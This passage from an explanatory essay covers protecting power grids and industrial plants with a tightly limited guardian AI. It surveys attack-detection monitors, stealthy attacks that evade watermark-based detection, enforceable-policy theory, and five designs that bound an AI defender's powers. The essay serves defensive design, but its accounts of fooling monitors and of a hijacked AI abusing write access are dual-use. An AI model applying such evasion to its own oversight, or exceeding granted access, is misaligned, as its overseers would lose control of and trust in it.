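| Static | Checks whether the readings at one moment fit together | Read |
| Dynamic | Also checks whether they follow from earlier readings according to the plant's equations | Read |
| Active | Does what a dynamic monitor does, while adding test signals to the plant | Read and write |

A static monitor misses every attack that acts only on the physical process. If someone opens a valve and the tank starts to drain, each reading is still a possible water level, so each snapshot looks fine. A dynamic monitor can detect that the level is falling faster than the known flows allow.

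To fool a dynamic monitor, the attacker has to stay consistent with the plant's physics at every instant. Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this only if the plant can move in a way that the sensors don't register. For a plant with ordinary equations of motion, this means that some state *x*(*t*) other than zero, together with some attack *u*(*t*), satisfies both of these conditions at all times:

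*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*

0 = *Cx* + *Du*

*A* describes how the plant moves by itself, *B* where the attacker can push it, *C* what the sensors measure, and *D* which readings the attacker can falsify. The first line means the movement obeys the plant's physics, and the second means it adds nothing to the readings. The thief satisfies the second line by falsifying the gauge, but an attacker doesn't always need to falsify readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an attack that destabilizes a small model power grid without altering any measurement, because its effects cancel out where the sensors are.

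Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an active monitor does no better than a passive one against the best possible attack, even if the attacker doesn't know the monitor's test signal. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the plant's response to the test signal and its response to everything else. The test signal adds the same response whether or not there is an attack, so if the attack already makes the rest of the readings look normal, the total will look normal too, whatever the test signal is.

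An attack that is undetectable in a plant without random noise remains undetectable when noise is present, and the attacker can then also make an attack resemble the noise.

### Physical watermarking

Other control engineers have nevertheless spent years designing test signals, mainly to detect replay attacks. In a replay attack, an intruder records readings from normal operation and later plays them back to the operators while interfering with the equipment. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did this while it damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

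A passive monitor can easily miss a replay of old sensor readings. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) explains that a plant in steady operation produces readings whose statistics stay the same over time, so an old recording looks normal. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common type of detector can fail in nonlinear plants too.

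The remedy is physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal, the watermark, to its commands and keeps a record of it. The plant responds slightly to the watermark, so genuine readings carry a trace of the latest signal, while a recording carries traces of older signals that don't match the controller's latest record.

A minimal example shows what this costs. Let *x* be the distance of a tank's level from its target, and suppose that the controls remove half of that distance at each step:

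*x*(*k* + 1) = 0.5*x*(*k*) + *φ*(*k*) + *w*(*k*)

Here *φ* is the watermark and *w* is natural noise with a variance of 1. (Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Both signals are random, average zero and start afresh at every step, and a sensor reads *x* without error. If the watermark has variance *U*, the variance of the level settles at

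Var(*x*) = (1 + *U*) / (1 − 0.5²) = (1 + *U*) / 0.75

A watermark with a variance of 0.1 therefore makes the level's variance 10% larger, raising it from 1.33 to 1.47.

To check for a replay, the detector multiplies each reading by the watermark that came just before it and averages the products. In normal operation the average tends toward *U*, because each reading contains that watermark. During a replay it tends toward zero, because the recording has nothing to do with the current watermark. Over *N* readings, the average during a replay fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of √(Var(*x*) × *U* / *N*). The normal value *U* is three of these standard deviations away from zero when

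*N* = 9 × Var(*x*) / *U*

| Watermark variance | Increase in the level's variance | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 132 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42 |

The weaker watermark needs just over two minutes at one reading per second, and more than two hours at one reading per minute. All of that time counts toward the detection time.

With a separation of three standard deviations and the alarm threshold halfway between zero and *U*, the detector with the weaker watermark would still miss about 7% of replays and raise a false alarm in about 7% of normal periods. Doubling the separation would bring both figures well below 1%, but would take 528 readings. Subtracting half of the previous reading from each one removes the part of the level left over from before. The detector then needs only about 99 readings with the weaker watermark, and 32 with the stronger, to reach three standard deviations.

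Liu and colleagues treat the choice of watermark as an optimization problem. The operator sets a limit on how much control performance can be lost, and the method finds the watermark that makes replays easiest to detect within that limit. It also estimates the plant's equations from data while the plant runs, because exact equations are often hard to obtain and may change over time.

### Why test signals expose some attackers and not others

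Watermarking exposes replays, and yet test signals don't help against the best possible attack. Both results hold because they concern different attackers.

An intruder who replays old readings throws away the live ones, which carry the trace of the current watermark. A better-informed intruder would keep the live readings and correct them. In the tank example, suppose the intruder adds 5 to the controls at every step. By itself, this raises the level by 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and eventually by almost 10. The intruder calculates this sequence and subtracts it from the live readings.

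The reported level then satisfies the original equation exactly, including the watermark, even if the intruder doesn't know the watermark. The products therefore still average *U*. The real level is 10 above target, more than eight times its normal standard deviation, but the detector won't flag this however many readings it collects.

But the intruder does need to know how the plant behaves. An intruder who thought 60% of each deviation remained, instead of half, would calculate that the push eventually adds 12.5. The reported level would then settle 2.5 below target, which is about two standard deviations, and a dynamic monitor would soon detect this without any watermark.

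| | Replay attacker in Liu and colleagues | Attacker in Pasqualetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the plant's equations? | Doesn't need to | Yes, exactly |
| Knows the plant's state? | Has only the sensor readings | Yes, completely and at all times |
| Knows the test signal? | No | No, and doesn't need to |
| What happens to the readings? | Old recordings replace them | The attacker can adjust them as they arrive |

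Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that a replay isn't the worst attack a defender might face, because an active monitor can detect it. Replays appeal to attackers because they are simple and, as Chen and colleagues note, require no model of the plant.

Which attackers to plan for depends on the guardian's purpose. An ordinary criminal or a small team might well settle for a replay attack. More capable attackers could probably learn the plant's equations, much as Liu and colleagues' method does, if they could record both its commands and its readings. A hostile superintelligence presumably would learn them, so watermarking adds the least protection against the attacker a guardian AI is mainly meant to stop.

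The theorem's assumptions somewhat favor the attacker, though, because nobody knows a real plant's equations exactly, and real pumps and generators are only approximately linear. In a nonlinear plant, the effects of the attack and the test signal may not simply add together, so an attacker might have to know the test signal after all to hide.

### How much access detection needs

A monitor that reads through a one-way link can detect any attack that leaves a trace the attacker can't falsify. Scanning a network for machines or loading new firmware onto a controller often leaves such a trace in the traffic, even if the sensor readings look normal. One-way monitoring fits the official advice to push data out of OT networks instead of letting outside systems connect in to fetch it.

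Some monitors need more read access than others, however. A dynamic monitor needs a good model of the plant and a nearly continuous stream of readings. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti et al., 2011) explains that grid control centers long relied on static checks, partly because their communication links were too slow for anything else. Faster links and better sensors have since removed that obstacle. A utility can now improve detection a great deal by giving the monitor more data, without letting it send any commands.

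If the attacker can falsify readings, a second sensor is usually better than a test signal. In the tank example, a separate gauge beyond the attacker's reach would read about 10 while the first reads about 0. Comparing the two once would expose the attack, which the watermark would never do, and the second gauge wouldn't disturb the tank.

Pasqualetti and colleagues found something similar in a standard test grid with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. An attacker who falsifies as few as four measurements can escape a static monitor. But a dynamic monitor always detects false measurement data if it has one exact measurement of the voltage angle at a bus, which describes the timing of the alternating current there. To fool a dynamic monitor, the attacker would have to make the false data match a movement that the grid could really make, and any such movement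 would also change that angle.

The result assumes an exact model and no noise, and it covers false data, not attacks on the grid's physical equipment. It also requires that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted sensor. An intrusion that compromises one gauge may also compromise a second gauge that shares its cable or software, just as two AI monitors with similar training may miss the same problems.

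Utilities can also protect the readings they already have. Chen and colleagues describe schemes in which the sensor encodes each reading with a random number and the receiver decodes it with a matching one. A replayed reading has the wrong number. Such schemes change the sensors but not the physical process. They need a secret that both ends share, or an extra channel between them. They don't help if the attacker tampers with the sensor before it encodes anything.

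In the remaining cases, a defender needs some write access just to observe the system. In one, engineers fear a replay attack but can't add or protect a sensor, so only a watermark will expose the replay. In another, a controller doesn't report what firmware it is running, so someone has to send it a query. Even a test signal such as a watermark carries some risk. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024) use random delays in the controls as a watermark in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, and caution that a badly designed version could destabilize the plant.

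The guardian doesn't have to hold this write access itself. A simple random-number generator inside the plant could add the watermark and send a copy of each value out through the one-way link, while hardware limits the watermark's size. A small program could query the controllers on a fixed schedule and send out their responses the same way. The guardian would receive everything it needed to detect the attack but have no electronic means of causing harm.

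An AI that only watches has no electronic means of preventing harm, so its alarms are useful only if a person or device with write access can respond in time. At the Polish energy sites, an early warning might have let the grid operator act before losing remote control. After that, a warning could only have prompted the operator to send a technician.

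## What can be prevented with limited authority

A veto is the smallest step beyond watching. It lets a defender block certain commands before they take effect, but not issue its own. Computer scientists have studied such guards since the 1970s and have proved which rules a veto can enforce and which need further powers.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It asked a panel of experts how to do this safely if some users were malicious and could run any program they liked. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a table of who may do what.

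Anderson set three requirements for the part of the system that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The third requirement matters because nobody can certify a system as secure without knowing that its guard works in every case. Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the guard either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson gave little weight to such break-in tests as proof of security, because if the testers fail, the owner learns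 only that the system's security is unknown.

A large AI model falls far short of the third requirement, because it contains billions of learned numbers and nobody can test its response to every input. But a guard doesn't need intelligence to meet the requirements. It has to be in the path of a substation's commands, but only to compare each command with a rule. The guardian AI could propose the rules from outside the path, just as it could propose relay settings, and a small, fully tested program or circuit could apply them, so the AI itself doesn't have to be in the path.

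### Rules that a veto can enforce

Suppose two feeders, A and B, carry power from a substation to customers. A hospital is connected to both, so it keeps power as long as one feeder's breaker stays closed. The utility wants a guard to enforce the rule "never open both feeders at once".

The guard sits between the control center and the two breakers. It reads the positions of both and blocks any command to open one while the other is open. It must count a breaker as open as soon as it lets the opening command through, because another command could arrive while the breaker is still moving. It never sends commands of its own, and it works the same way whether the person at the controls is an operator or an intruder.

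*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a limit on what such guards can do. Schneider considered monitors that observe a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. These monitors can't see the future, and Schneider proved that they can enforce at most "safety properties". The term covers rules against some bad event, where any violation shows at a definite moment. More exactly, if *σ* is a history of the system's steps, a rule is a safety property when

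*σ* breaks the rule ⇒ for some *i*, every history that starts with the first *i* steps of *σ* also breaks it.

The two-feeder rule qualifies because once the second breaker opens, nothing later can make the history acceptable. The rule "every feeder that opens must eventually close" does not qualify. However long a feeder has been open, it might still close later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Many rules about secrecy fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only what actually happens.

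Forbidding too much never breaks a safety property. A guard that refused every command to open a breaker would obey the two-feeder rule, but nobody could disconnect a line to repair it. Later researchers therefore also ask for transparency, meaning that the guard doesn't change behavior that already obeys the rule.

Several of Schneider's guards can also enforce all of their rules together just by running side by side, and each can stay with the one component it protects. A utility could put a small guard in each substation without connecting any of them to a central guardian.

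### Why a veto can't restore power

The utility's second rule is "restore power to a feeder within ten minutes of losing it". This rule is a safety property because a violation can be identified at a definite moment, when the tenth minute ends. But a guard with only a veto can't enforce it, because the rule is broken by time passing while the power is out, and the guard can't veto that.

Schneider recognized this exception and noted that it disappears if the deadline counts the system's steps instead of seconds, because a monitor can always stop a computer before its next step. This would be absurd at the substation, where a guard could enforce "restore power before the thousandth command" by freezing the controls after 999 commands. The rule would never be broken, but customers would stay without power indefinitely.

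*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes the exception part of a general theory. It divides actions into those that a guard can control, meaning prevent, and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Basin and colleagues compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time.

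A guard that can refuse logins can enforce the first rule, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock, because only a login can break that rule. It can't enforce the second rule, because a tick of the clock breaks it. Basin and colleagues proved that a guard of this kind can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action the guard controls. They also showed that a program can check this condition before anyone builds the guard, provided the rule is written in a suitably simple formal language.

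### Suppressing and inserting actions

To meet the ten-minute deadline, a guard would need the power to act. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes two powers beyond halting a system. One is to suppress an action and let the system continue, and the other is to insert actions of the guard's own. A guard with both powers is an edit automaton.

To enforce a deadline, a guard must be able to insert actions. In one of Bauer and colleagues' examples, a program must release a resource by a certain point, and the guard inserts the release if the program hasn't done so. Likewise, a guard at the substation could send a command to close the breaker after nine minutes.

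A guard that can suppress actions can also pretend to carry out a series of them while holding them back, then release them all once the series turns out to be legal. In a bank transfer, for example, taking money from one account breaks the rules unless the same sum arrives in another, so the guard holds the withdrawal until it sees the deposit. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can use this technique to enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, along with many rules that aren't safety properties.

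The technique seldom suits physical equipment. If the guard pretended to open a breaker, the control center would believe that a live line was dead and might send a crew to work on it. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a guard can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. A guard also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on its timing, as most switching on a power grid does. An edit automaton is therefore useful in a substation for dropping a bad command or adding a missing one at the right time.

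Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, designed edit automata for industrial controllers that malware may already have infected. A small separate device called a proxy sits between each controller and the rest of the plant. It removes incorrect commands, and if the controller fails to produce a correct command, the proxy sends one itself. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment system with five pieces of malware, running the proxies on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can configure for a particular task.

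Someone now has to secure the proxy, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that this is much easier than securing the controller. The controller does all the complicated work and receives all the upgrades, while the proxy enforces one rule based on the physics of the plant. The proxy has no internet or USB connection, and nobody can reconfigure it while it runs. If they are right, even a guard that can insert commands can stay small and isolated enough to meet Anderson's requirements.

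Inserting a command is more dangerous than refusing one. If the guard closes a breaker while a crew is working on the line, it could kill someone. The guard can enforce "send a close command within ten minutes", but the utility wants the power back on, and the command doesn't guarantee that. A fallen tree may still be touching the line, in which case the relay will open the breaker again, or the high-voltage supply to the substation may be dead.

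### The smallest set of powers

Engineers had already studied similar questions for factories and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor can prevent some events but not others. In the basic version, the supervisor can't force anything to happen. The theory gives a test for whether the supervisor's powers are enough.

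Let *L* be the set of all histories that are physically possible, and let *K* be the histories that the rule permits, including the beginnings of longer permitted histories. Let *Σ*ᵤ be the events that the supervisor can't prevent. The supervisor can hold the system to exactly the histories in *K* only if

*KΣ*ᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

The left side contains every physically possible history that consists of a permitted history followed by one unpreventable event. The condition requires all of these to be permitted too. Otherwise an unpreventable event could turn a permitted history into a forbidden one.

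The two-feeder rule fails this test if the utility takes it literally. Protective relays open breakers without going through the guard. Suppose a storm brings down a tree on feeder A and then another on feeder B. The history "A trips" is permitted and "A trips, B trips" is forbidden, but the guard can't prevent the second trip. It also couldn't avoid the problem by being more cautious beforehand, since it can't prevent the first trip either.

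If the utility also gave the guard a veto over the relays, the guard would respond to the second tree by holding a breaker closed while the surge destroyed the equipment. A better solution is to change the rule to "no command may open a feeder while the other is open". Relay trips can't break this rule, so it passes the test, and the guard needs only the veto it already had. The hospital is still exposed to a double fault, which is one reason for it to have its own generator.

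The same method identifies the powers needed for each rule considered so far. In the second row, the utility wants to allow time for a line to clear after a fault.

| Rule | What the guard must observe | What it must block | What it must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command opens a feeder while the other is open | Breaker positions and open commands | Some open commands | Nothing |
| No command closes a feeder for three minutes after a relay trips it | Trips, close commands and the clock | Some close commands | Nothing |
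| Someone sends a close command within ten minutes of an outage | Breaker positions, close commands and the clock | Nothing | A close command, if nobody else sends one |
| Power returns within ten minutes of an outage | No power over commands is enough | – | – |

In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) analyze the European Union's privacy law in this way. They label each action by whether the guard can observe, suppress or cause it, and a program then checks whether the guard can enforce a given rule. When it can't, their options include giving the guard more powers and rewording the rule. For a guardian AI, it makes sense to try rewording first, because each new power gives the guardian's failures another way to affect the grid.

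If a supervisor can't enforce a rule exactly, it may still be able to enforce a stricter one. Ramadge and Wonham showed that there is always a single least restrictive version that works, although it may permit nothing, as with the literal two-feeder rule. They illustrated this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can lock every door except one, and must ensure that the animals never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. The animals' positions can combine in 25 ways, but the supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham calculated has only two states. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor locks the other one in.

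The calculation becomes impractical for large systems. Two breakers have four combinations of positions, but 100 breakers have 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. It's easier to calculate a separate supervisor for each rule, but Ramadge and Wonham warn that supervisors that work well alone can block each other. Suppose a dead line has a guard at each end. Each guard keeps its breaker open until the line is live, to avoid sending power into a line that may be damaged. One guard alone would cause no problem, because the breaker at the other end could close first. With both guards, the line stays dead, even though neither breaks its rule. Schneider's result that guards combine easily still holds here, because it guarantees only that the bad events don't happen, not that electricity is delivered.

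### Who should hold the power to restore

A computer that protects military secrets can stop when something goes wrong, and the secrets stay safe. A power grid has to keep supplying electricity, so stopping it is often the harm an attacker wants. This is a serious objection to a guardian that has only a veto, because someone must also be able to close breakers to restore power.

But the theorems don't require the guard and the restorer to be the same system. Operators already close breakers remotely. If the link to the control center fails, as it did in Poland, a simple local device called an automatic recloser can handle some of the restoration. It waits for a set time after a fault, closes the breaker, and stops trying after a few failed attempts. It needs no AI, and a separate guard can block it when a crew has marked the line as unsafe.

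A recloser can't plan how to rebuild a grid after a large blackout, however. That can involve switching many breakers in the right order while keeping supply and demand in balance. Human operators plan this work today, but attackers might disable their computers first or damage so many sites that the operators can't keep up. A guardian AI that could send commands might restore power sooner. Even then, it could send its plan to operators for approval, or small local guards could check each of its commands. The local guards would still provide some protection when no operator was available, but only against the guardian's mistakes that their rules cover.

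Even with the veto, an intruder who controls the operators' screens can open feeder A whenever B is closed, because the rule allows it. The hospital keeps its power, but customers who depend on A alone lose theirs. A stricter rule would protect more of them but obstruct more of the operators' ordinary work. Under either rule, a device or person that can restore power limits how long an outage lasts, unless the intruder keeps reopening the breaker.

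### Mistaken rules and unguarded paths

These theorems all assume that the rule is right. Suppose a fire breaks out under both feeders and the firefighters need both lines dead. The guard will block the command to open the second breaker, as designed. The utility could add an emergency override, but an intruder who reached it could bypass the guard. A key switch inside the substation would be safer than a button on the operators' screens, though someone would have to travel there to use it.

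No program can check whether a rule captures what people meant. Hublet and colleagues found several inaccuracies in an earlier formal version of the privacy law when they converted parts of it. Their software can determine whether a rule is enforceable, but they rely on legal experts to judge whether it is faithful to the law. At a substation, engineers and operators would have to make that judgment, even if an AI proposed the rules.

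The theorems also assume that the guard sees every relevant action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including any hidden deep in the system. Likewise, a breaker can be opened without an open command that the guard could refuse. Someone at the substation could open it by hand. An intruder could lower a relay's threshold until ordinary current trips the breaker, or replace the software inside the relay.

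Industrial controllers have many security weaknesses. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2022) examined 23 models from 13 leading vendors and found weak access controls and poorly protected communications. It also found that a control program loaded onto a device could misuse its privileges to take over the software that runs it, without exploiting a memory bug. A guard that checks only the commands from the control center would miss this kind of attack.

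The utility could move the guard closer to the breaker, for instance onto the wire that carries the relay's trip signal, where it would also catch signals from a hacked relay. But the guard would need its own measurement of the current to distinguish a malicious trip from a legitimate one, and a fault in the guard could stop the breaker from opening during a short circuit. A guard placed where fewer actions can get around it can also cause damage more directly when it fails.

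False readings can also defeat the guard. Lanotte and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the sensors, or alter their signals before the signals reach the proxy. If such an attacker makes breaker A look closed when it is open, the guard will let someone open B. A more sophisticated guard might do no better, as with the undetectable theft from a water tank.

A superintelligent attacker couldn't persuade or outwit a circuit that only compares two breaker positions. But it could look for ways to open a breaker that the engineers had failed to list, or for a harmful sequence of commands that no rule forbids. As with Anderson's point about break-in tests, failing to find such a gap doesn't show that none exists. The guarantee is most convincing for equipment simple enough that people can list every way to operate it.

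## Designs that give the defender narrow powers

An AI might catch dangers that fixed rules miss, because it can judge commands in context. For example, it could notice that the operator whose account sent a command is on vacation. But it can also judge wrongly, so engineers have looked for ways to let it act within limits.

The five designs below are ordered by how much power they give the defender, from least to most. Most of the examples use the substation whose two feeders, A and B, supply a hospital. In every design, something other than the AI has to enforce the limits on the AI's power, because an AI that has only been told not to open breakers can still open them if it goes wrong.

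### An adviser whose proposals need approval

In the design that gives the AI the least power, the substation's data flows out over a one-way link to the AI, which proposes actions to an operator. It might report that someone has changed the settings of feeder A's relay and suggest opening that feeder's breaker until a technician has checked the relay. Only the operator sends commands into the substation.

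In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies from five other countries advised utilities to push data out of OT networks without giving the AI persistent access back in, and to limit an AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved. The agencies also think large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in OT, partly because these models can invent plausible but false information.

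Researchers are already building advisers for power systems. Georgia Tech (2026) describes one, from its GridLogic project, that estimates in real time how secure the grid is. The researchers trained it on detailed simulations of thousands of operating conditions, so it can skip the lengthy calculations that operators normally wait for. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, by Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, proposes an adviser for fleets of small nuclear reactors. One AI agent has read-only access to the software and traffic of a plant, which so far is simulated, and another agent proposes repairs. The two can communicate only through a supervising agent, fixed filters screen what goes in and out, and human operators take part in any decision that affects the plant.

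If the adviser vanishes, the operators carry on without it, though perhaps less well than before. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If the adviser errs or is hijacked, it can do damage only if an operator believes it. An attacker may be able to mislead the adviser without breaking into it. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies from security researcher Saman Zonouz's laboratory have shown that false data can trick AI systems.

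Operators therefore need a way to check the AI's advice without going through the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training them to compare its output with other sensors and with what they see and hear themselves. At the substation, someone could read the relay's settings from its front panel before the operator opens feeder A.

### Approving actions in advance

One objection to having a person approve each proposal is that it is too slow, and that people who approve things all day stop checking them. Suppose the adviser makes 200 proposals a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, which is more than one operator can do in a shift, so some proposals will go through unread. Fast attacks make the problem worse, because an operator would have time to check only two proposals during the six-minute takeover in Booz Allen's research.

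Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the people approving a grid-defending AI's actions would tire, but there are reasons to expect fatigue to be a problem. False alarms overwhelmed one team in CISA's mock attack, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list false alarms from AI as a hazard because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

The usual reply is to approve some actions beforehand, as Medairy and Turner suggest. If 190 of the 200 daily proposals are routine and easy to reverse, the operators can authorize that class once, and reviewing the remaining ten takes half an hour. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US agencies and departments, recommends this kind of preparation for human responders. ("Zero trust" means that nobody gets access merely because they are already inside the network.) Under its guidance, a utility's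 plan should define when and where to disconnect systems and name who has authority to do it.

Even with advance approval, someone or something must determine during the attack whether the agreed conditions hold. If the rule is "the AI may disconnect the office network in an emergency" and the AI declares the emergency, it can disconnect the network at any time. The rule restrains the AI only if a separate device can check the condition, as it could if the condition were "a controller's firmware has changed outside a maintenance window".

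Attackers can exploit such rules too. An intruder who knows that a firmware change triggers disconnection could change some firmware to make the utility's own defense cut the link. So advance approval suits actions that do little harm even when an attacker provokes them, and one way to judge the other four designs is by how many such actions they include.

### A veto over listed commands

In the second design, the AI can hold back certain dangerous commands but can't send any of its own. A small device in the path of the substation's commands stores a fixed list of the dangerous ones, which might include opening a feeder's breaker and changing a relay's settings. Other commands pass straight through. When a listed command arrives, the device waits a moment in case the AI asks it to hold the command. That request is the only thing the AI can send into the substation.

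This adds judgment to the two-feeder rule. For example, the AI might hold an intruder's command to open feeder A because it came from an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning.

The designers have to decide what happens when the AI doesn't respond. If the device lets listed commands through, a crash removes only the AI's protection, but an attacker can remove that protection by crashing the AI. If the device holds them, a crash stops operators from using those commands. For the substation, letting them through is probably better, provided the two-feeder rule, which works without the AI, still applies.

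A mistaken veto delays a command that someone needs, as when firefighters want both lines dead. An attacker who hijacks the device can delay commands on purpose or let an accomplice's commands through. To reduce the damage, the device could release any held command after ten minutes, and a key switch on site could release it sooner. CISA similarly advises engineers to carefully limit the blocking powers of security software that monitors individual OT computers, since it may otherwise interfere with operators' work or with processes that matter for safety.

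### A switch that cuts network links

The AI in the third design can send the substation one signal, which opens a switch on the communications cable and disconnects the substation from outside networks. The electrical equipment keeps running, so the relays still protect the lines and the hospital keeps its power.

This is tolerable only if the site can run alone, as the Polish energy sites did. CISA recommends designing each zone of an OT network to depend as little as possible on outside networks for critical functions. If a plant can't run this way, aggressive isolation can itself disrupt the process and cause an accident. CISA advises security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation and for how long, and sometimes to start with a milder separation at a chosen point in the network.

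If an AI outside the substation cuts the only link, it can no longer observe the intruder or reconnect the site. The switch could instead cut only the inbound connection and leave the one-way link running, so the AI could keep observing. A timer or a technician would restore the inbound connection. This would also stop a hijacked AI from keeping the site isolated indefinitely, unless it could reset the timer by repeating the disconnect signal. A daily limit on disconnections would prevent that.

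If the AI stops working, the links stay up. If it errs at one substation, the operators lose remote control of it for a while. In the worst case, a hijacked AI disconnects hundreds of sites during a storm, when the control center most needs to know where relays are tripping. The electricity would keep flowing at first, but repairs would be much slower. A utility could prevent this by giving the AI control of only a few disconnect switches, or by requiring an operator to approve each disconnection after the third.

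### Emergency access that operators open and that expires

In the fourth design, the AI normally has no control over the substation. An operator who judges that it needs some grants it write access to particular devices for a limited time, such as 30 minutes. Any command within that scope can get through until a timer ends the access. The AI could use the time to delete malware from a controller or restore a relay's settings.

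Utilities already limit people's powers by making some access temporary. CISA describes two kinds. "Break-glass" accounts are for emergencies, and CISA wants them to be short-lived and strictly audited. "Just-in-time" access covers planned work, and operators often use it to restrict a vendor's remote connection to a maintenance window. CISA considers emergency access indispensable in operational technology (OT), because rigid access controls could otherwise stop staff from making a plant safe. Staff also need to get this access promptly, or they will find unofficial ways around the controls.

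*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* applies the idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for an agent's high-impact actions, fresh proof of identity before every privileged command, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

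Expiry can fail simply because a system relies on an old permission check. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at startup and keeps using the stored result. An attacker who compromises one of its components can then use functions that should have required a new check each time. The timer at the substation should therefore disconnect the AI directly when its access expires, rather than just send it a notice.

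Limiting access this way makes a hijacked AI harmless most of the time. If operators open access for a total of ten hours a year, the AI has write access for about 0.1% of the year. An attacker can wait for those hours or stage an incident so that the operators open access, so the low figure is less reassuring against attacks than against random faults. Damage can also outlast the access, because thirty minutes is enough time to create a hidden account or load altered firmware that stays after access ends. To catch this, the utility could record the devices' software and settings before opening access, and compare them afterward using equipment that the AI can't reach.

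If the AI vanishes, the operators use the same emergency accounts themselves. Here too they need to stay in practice.

### Simplex: a simple controller that can overrule the AI

The fifth design lets the AI run equipment continuously. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, under the name Simplex, for control software that was too complicated to verify. It pairs the complicated controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor leaves the complicated controller in charge as long as the simple one could still rescue the system, and otherwise switches to the simple one. Aviation engineers use the broader term "runtime assurance" for this approach. F-16 fighters have a related system that takes over from the human pilot when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

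The monitor has to switch before the danger arrives, and a water tank shows how much before. Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills the tank, and the simple controller can only switch the pump off. Let *H* be the height at which the tank overflows, *r* the fastest rate at which the water can rise, *T* the time between the monitor's checks and *d* the time the pump takes to stop. The monitor may leave the AI in charge only if the level *h* satisfies

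*h* ≤ *H* − *r*(*T* + *d*)

In the worst case, the AI runs the pump at full power right after a check while nobody draws water. The level rises for *T* minutes until the next check, then for another *d* minutes while the pump slows down. With an overflow height of 500 cm, a maximum rise of 10 cm a minute, a check every minute and three minutes to stop the pump, the limit is 500 − 10 × 4 = 460 cm. If the monitor checked only every ten minutes, the limit would fall to 370 cm. The AI's freedom depends on how quickly the simple system can detect a problem and respond, much as a defender's chances depend on the time condition.

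This proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. It covers a crash, a bad decision and a deliberate attempt to flood the site, because it allows for the worst the pump can do. It assumes that the AI can't alter the monitor, the simple controller or the level gauge, so these need separate hardware. If the AI stops running, the simple controller takes over. In a real tank, that controller would also have to start the pump when the level got too low, with a similar margin at the bottom.

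The guarantee covers only overflowing. A hijacked AI could still start and stop the pump until the motor wore out, or leave the tank almost empty during a large fire. Engineers can add rules against both, but any guard prevents only the harms its designers thought of.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give advice similar in structure to Simplex, though they don't mention it. They recommend fail-safe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control when a set threshold is crossed, such as the AI's output falling below a safety standard. Simplex also requires proof that the fallback can still rescue the process at the moment it takes over, which their advice does not. That proof matters most for fast processes, where the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

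Simplex is harder to apply to a power grid than to a tank. Switching a pump off is nearly always a safe way to prevent an overflow, but no single action makes a grid safe. The simple controller would have to keep supply and demand balanced, and whether it could do so from a given state depends on thousands of devices elsewhere. Applying Simplex to one generator or battery is easier than applying it to a whole grid.

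### Safety instrumented systems

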